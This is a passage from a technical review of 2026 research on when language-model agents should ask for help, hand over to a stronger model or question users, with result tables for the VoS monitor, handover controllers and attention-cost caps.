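Li and colleagues used their table to train a monitor called VoS, for "value of steering". It works as follows:

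1. A regression predicts how much a correction at a given step would change the final score. Its inputs are the 14 measures and the step number, and its training targets are the changes in the table, including the losses on successful runs.
2. To limit harm, the designers take the highest prediction from each successful training run and set a threshold that only a small share of them reach. With 200 successful runs and a limit of 10%, 20 runs would reach it.
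3. They choose the limit, between 5% and 30%, that gives the best score on the training runs.
4. In a new run, VoS applies the correction at the first step whose prediction reaches the threshold. In another version, the run finishes first, and VoS then goes back to the step with the highest prediction if that reaches the threshold.

The limit on harm is a target that new runs may exceed, since they may differ from the training runs. The table gives the scores with memory-based guidance, which worked best of the four.

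| Task and agent | No correction | VoS, during the run | VoS, after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 71.1 | 78.4 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 65.6 | 67.1 |

VoS scored 7.8 points higher on average than no correction. It beat the best of five earlier uncertainty-based methods in 11 of the 12 settings, by 2.9 points on average. Nearly half of the total gain over no correction comes from Qwen's two household-chore settings, and without them the average gain is 4.9 points. Part of the gain also comes from rerunning the agent from the chosen step. Subtracting the gain from a rerun with no message reduces Gemma's gain on ALFWorld from 10.7 points to 5.0 when correction comes after the run, and eliminates Qwen's gain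 on AppWorld when correction comes during the run.

For an agent deciding whether to call a stronger model, it is more relevant to compare two ways of timing that call. The researchers tested a VoS monitor built for getting help from a stronger model against ReDAct's rule, which calls the same stronger model when perplexity is high. Each could make one call per run. These are the gains for Gemma, in points.

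| Task | Perplexity threshold, during the run | VoS, during the run | Perplexity threshold, after the run | VoS, after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| ALFWorld | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| WebShop | 1.9 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 4.6 |

VoS gained at least about twice as much in every case, though the gains were small. It also used 14 measures rather than one, so the difference may come from better information as well as from the training target.

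In another test, on AppWorld with Gemma, the researchers kept all the measures and changed only the monitor's training target, from the benefit of a correction to failure. When used after the run, this version scored 69.3, against 73.4 for the original and 69.0 for no correction. This is unsurprising, because outcome labels contain little information about individual steps. But when used during the run, it scored 72.5, against 73.6 for the original. So for an agent that asks for help as it works, a good failure predictor achieved about three quarters of the original's gain, at least in this one setting.

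### Risk against benefit with a much stronger helper

In *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026), Zhang, Wan and colleagues found that the training target mattered far more. They ran small agents partway through ALFWorld tasks, then tried three actions from the same point: carrying on, handing over to a perfect expert, and quitting. A success scored 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0, minus small penalties for the handover and for each step. They measured each controller by its regret, the average gap between its score and the score the best action would have received.

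With the same inputs and otherwise the same method, training to predict failure gave a regret of 0.51, while training to predict the value of handing over gave 0.09. Predicting failure did worse because a high risk of failure doesn't distinguish cases where the agent should hand over from cases where it should quit. When the predicted chance of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of case were mixed all along the scale. Recalibration can't separate them because it keeps the cases in the same order of risk. It cut the calibration error of the agents' confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318.

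The researchers then let controllers hand over to GPT-5.4 on 300 new tasks.

| Controller | Tasks handed over | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered by risk of failure | 48% | 37% |
| Trained on the results of each action | 35% | 45% |
| Always hands over | 100% | 40% |

Handing over every task did worse than handing over a third of them, so the small agents evidently finished some tasks that GPT-5.4 would have failed. The controllers could also quit, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better quitting and how much from better handovers. By the researchers' own scoring, the best controller did only 0.03 better per task than quitting every task at the start.

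The advantage was also smaller on other tasks. Regret fell from 0.245 to 0.169 on simulated science experiments and from 0.423 to 0.394 on grade-school maths, and the change on HotpotQA could be due to chance. On grade-school maths and HotpotQA, the "help" was the same model checking its own answer, which rarely helps much at any point. If a helper always succeeds, the risk of failure is again enough to decide when to ask, because the value of help then depends only on how well the agent would do alone. The choice of target matters most when a helper can fix some likely failures but not others.

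In some settings, a rule based on risk intervenes at the wrong times. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) reports that the link between a model's uncertainty and the usefulness of intervening is positive for some tasks and model families and negative for others. On a set of fact-checking questions, one method that added extra votes when the model seemed to need them used over 16 times the usual compute and scored 32.2%, compared with 37.0% for never intervening.

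Training an agent on the value of help requires replaying runs and trying the alternatives. Zhang, Wan and colleagues found that this roughly doubled the resources needed to collect each example, although running only a quarter of the extra trials kept 92% of the benefit. As with Min and colleagues' controller, such replays are feasible in a simulated house but not when the helper is a busy engineer.

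### Giving the agent the numbers

An estimate of the agent's own chance of success may still be useful as one input to the decision. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gives an agent explicit probabilities and lets it reason about what to do. The first test is a puzzle in which one of three boxes holds a prize, and the agent can either guess or check a box first, which shrinks the prize. Qwen3-8B followed the best policy in 94% of cases when given the probability for each box, and in 23% without the probabilities. With its reasoning switched off, it did so in only 20% of cases, even with the probabilities.

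In the question-answering test, searching multiplied the reward by a discount between 0.1 and 0.65. The agent should search when its chance of being right after a search, times the discount, is higher than its chance of being right from memory. Searching every time gave 58% accuracy, so with a discount of 0.5, the agent should search when its chance of being right from memory is below 0.29. The model's stated confidence was badly inflated, with a calibration error of 0.618. The researchers used graded questions to reduce that error to 0.029, then put the corrected confidence in the prompt. The average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293.

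That gain is small, and it comes from the setting most favorable to confidence. Ding and colleagues used the same figure for the chance of success after a search on every question, which is the condition under which a confidence threshold is enough to decide when to search.

They also tested whether explicit probabilities still help after RL, in a task where the agent had to read a data file of unknown format. The agent could test its guess about the format or go straight to writing the code, and both reduced the reward. RL alone produced an agent that always ran a test first, whatever the size of these penalties. Adding the probabilities to the prompt during RL produced an agent that took the penalties into account, and raised the average reward from 0.259 to 0.268. This supports giving an agent explicit probabilities even after RL. But these were probabilities of file formats, which a tiny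 separate model estimated from the file's name, so the result doesn't show that an estimate of the agent's own ability would help after RL.

A model may decide badly even when it has the right numbers. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) let seven open models consult an expert at various point penalties. At the highest penalty for waiting, a right answer from the expert earned at most −0.5 points, while a wrong answer from the model itself earned 0. Asking therefore always scored lower than answering, yet the models asked between 21% and 94% of the time. In a wider test of 46 models, 16 asked more than half the time at that penalty.

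All seven models could tell which of two numbers was larger, but they chose the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time when given the accuracies and the cost. When given the two expected scores already worked out, they chose it 83.4% to 99.7% of the time. But in real question answering, printing the expected scores in the prompt made the models' own answers less accurate, by 6 to 36 points in one version of the test. Choosing between two sources of an answer when there is a cost seems harder for models than the decisions in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, where they mostly acted in line with their own inflated estimates.

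A program that compared expected scores made better decisions about when to ask the expert than the models did. With the model's and the expert's answers held fixed, it earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question. It did just as well when it used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence on the particular question. The penalty for asking varied widely in this test, so a rule that took it into account already made most of the right choices. Stated confidence may have added nothing because it was a weak signal of which questions were hard for the model. One of the eight models gave every question the same confidence.

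### What a question costs the person who answers it

The rule h − p > c also needs a value for c, which depends on the question when the helper is a person. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) penalizes an agent 1 unit of attention for each question it asks a user, up to 1 more if the question is hard to read, and up to 1 more if the agent could have done without the answer. A language model scores the two additions. To check the measure, two people compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. In 75% of their judgements, excluding ties, they found the conversation with the higher penalty more tiring.

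Eight models handled customer-service and shopping tasks for simulated users. With no limit on questions, they asked an average of 2.84 per task. The researchers then set a limit.

| Most questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Reward lost, out of 100 | Benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

The agents kept 86% to 94% of their total reward under these caps, but they earned much of that reward without asking anything. The last column is a fairer measure because it counts only the gain from asking. Agents limited to a single question kept about half of that gain.

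A cap is better for users who would give up more than about two points of reward, the break-even point, to save one unit of their attention. Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention they required by only 16%.

Some models gained much more from their questions than others. On telecom support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and scored 5.5 points higher than it did without asking, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. Setting the same limit on questions for every model would therefore be a mistake, and models that ask well should be allowed more.

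An agent under a cap still has to choose which questions to ask. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, having the agent check each proposed question against a record of what the user had already said saved another 13% of the attention cost with little loss of reward. The same check without the record made the agents' questions worse. With three GPT models under the same cap, a filter that estimated how much information each question would bring earned 4.6 fewer points at equal cost than using no filter. In theory, an agent should estimate the value of help, but a poor estimate can lead to worse results than making no estimate.

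Agents can also ask too little. On the shopping tasks, users held back about seven requirements each, and even with no cap the agents obtained only 31% of them.

All of these users were simulated, and the results depended on how they behaved. With GPT-6-Astra and a cap of one question, checking against the record raised the reward by 11.7 points when users revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmarks' original instructions. Nobody yet knows which kind of simulated user behaves more like a real customer.
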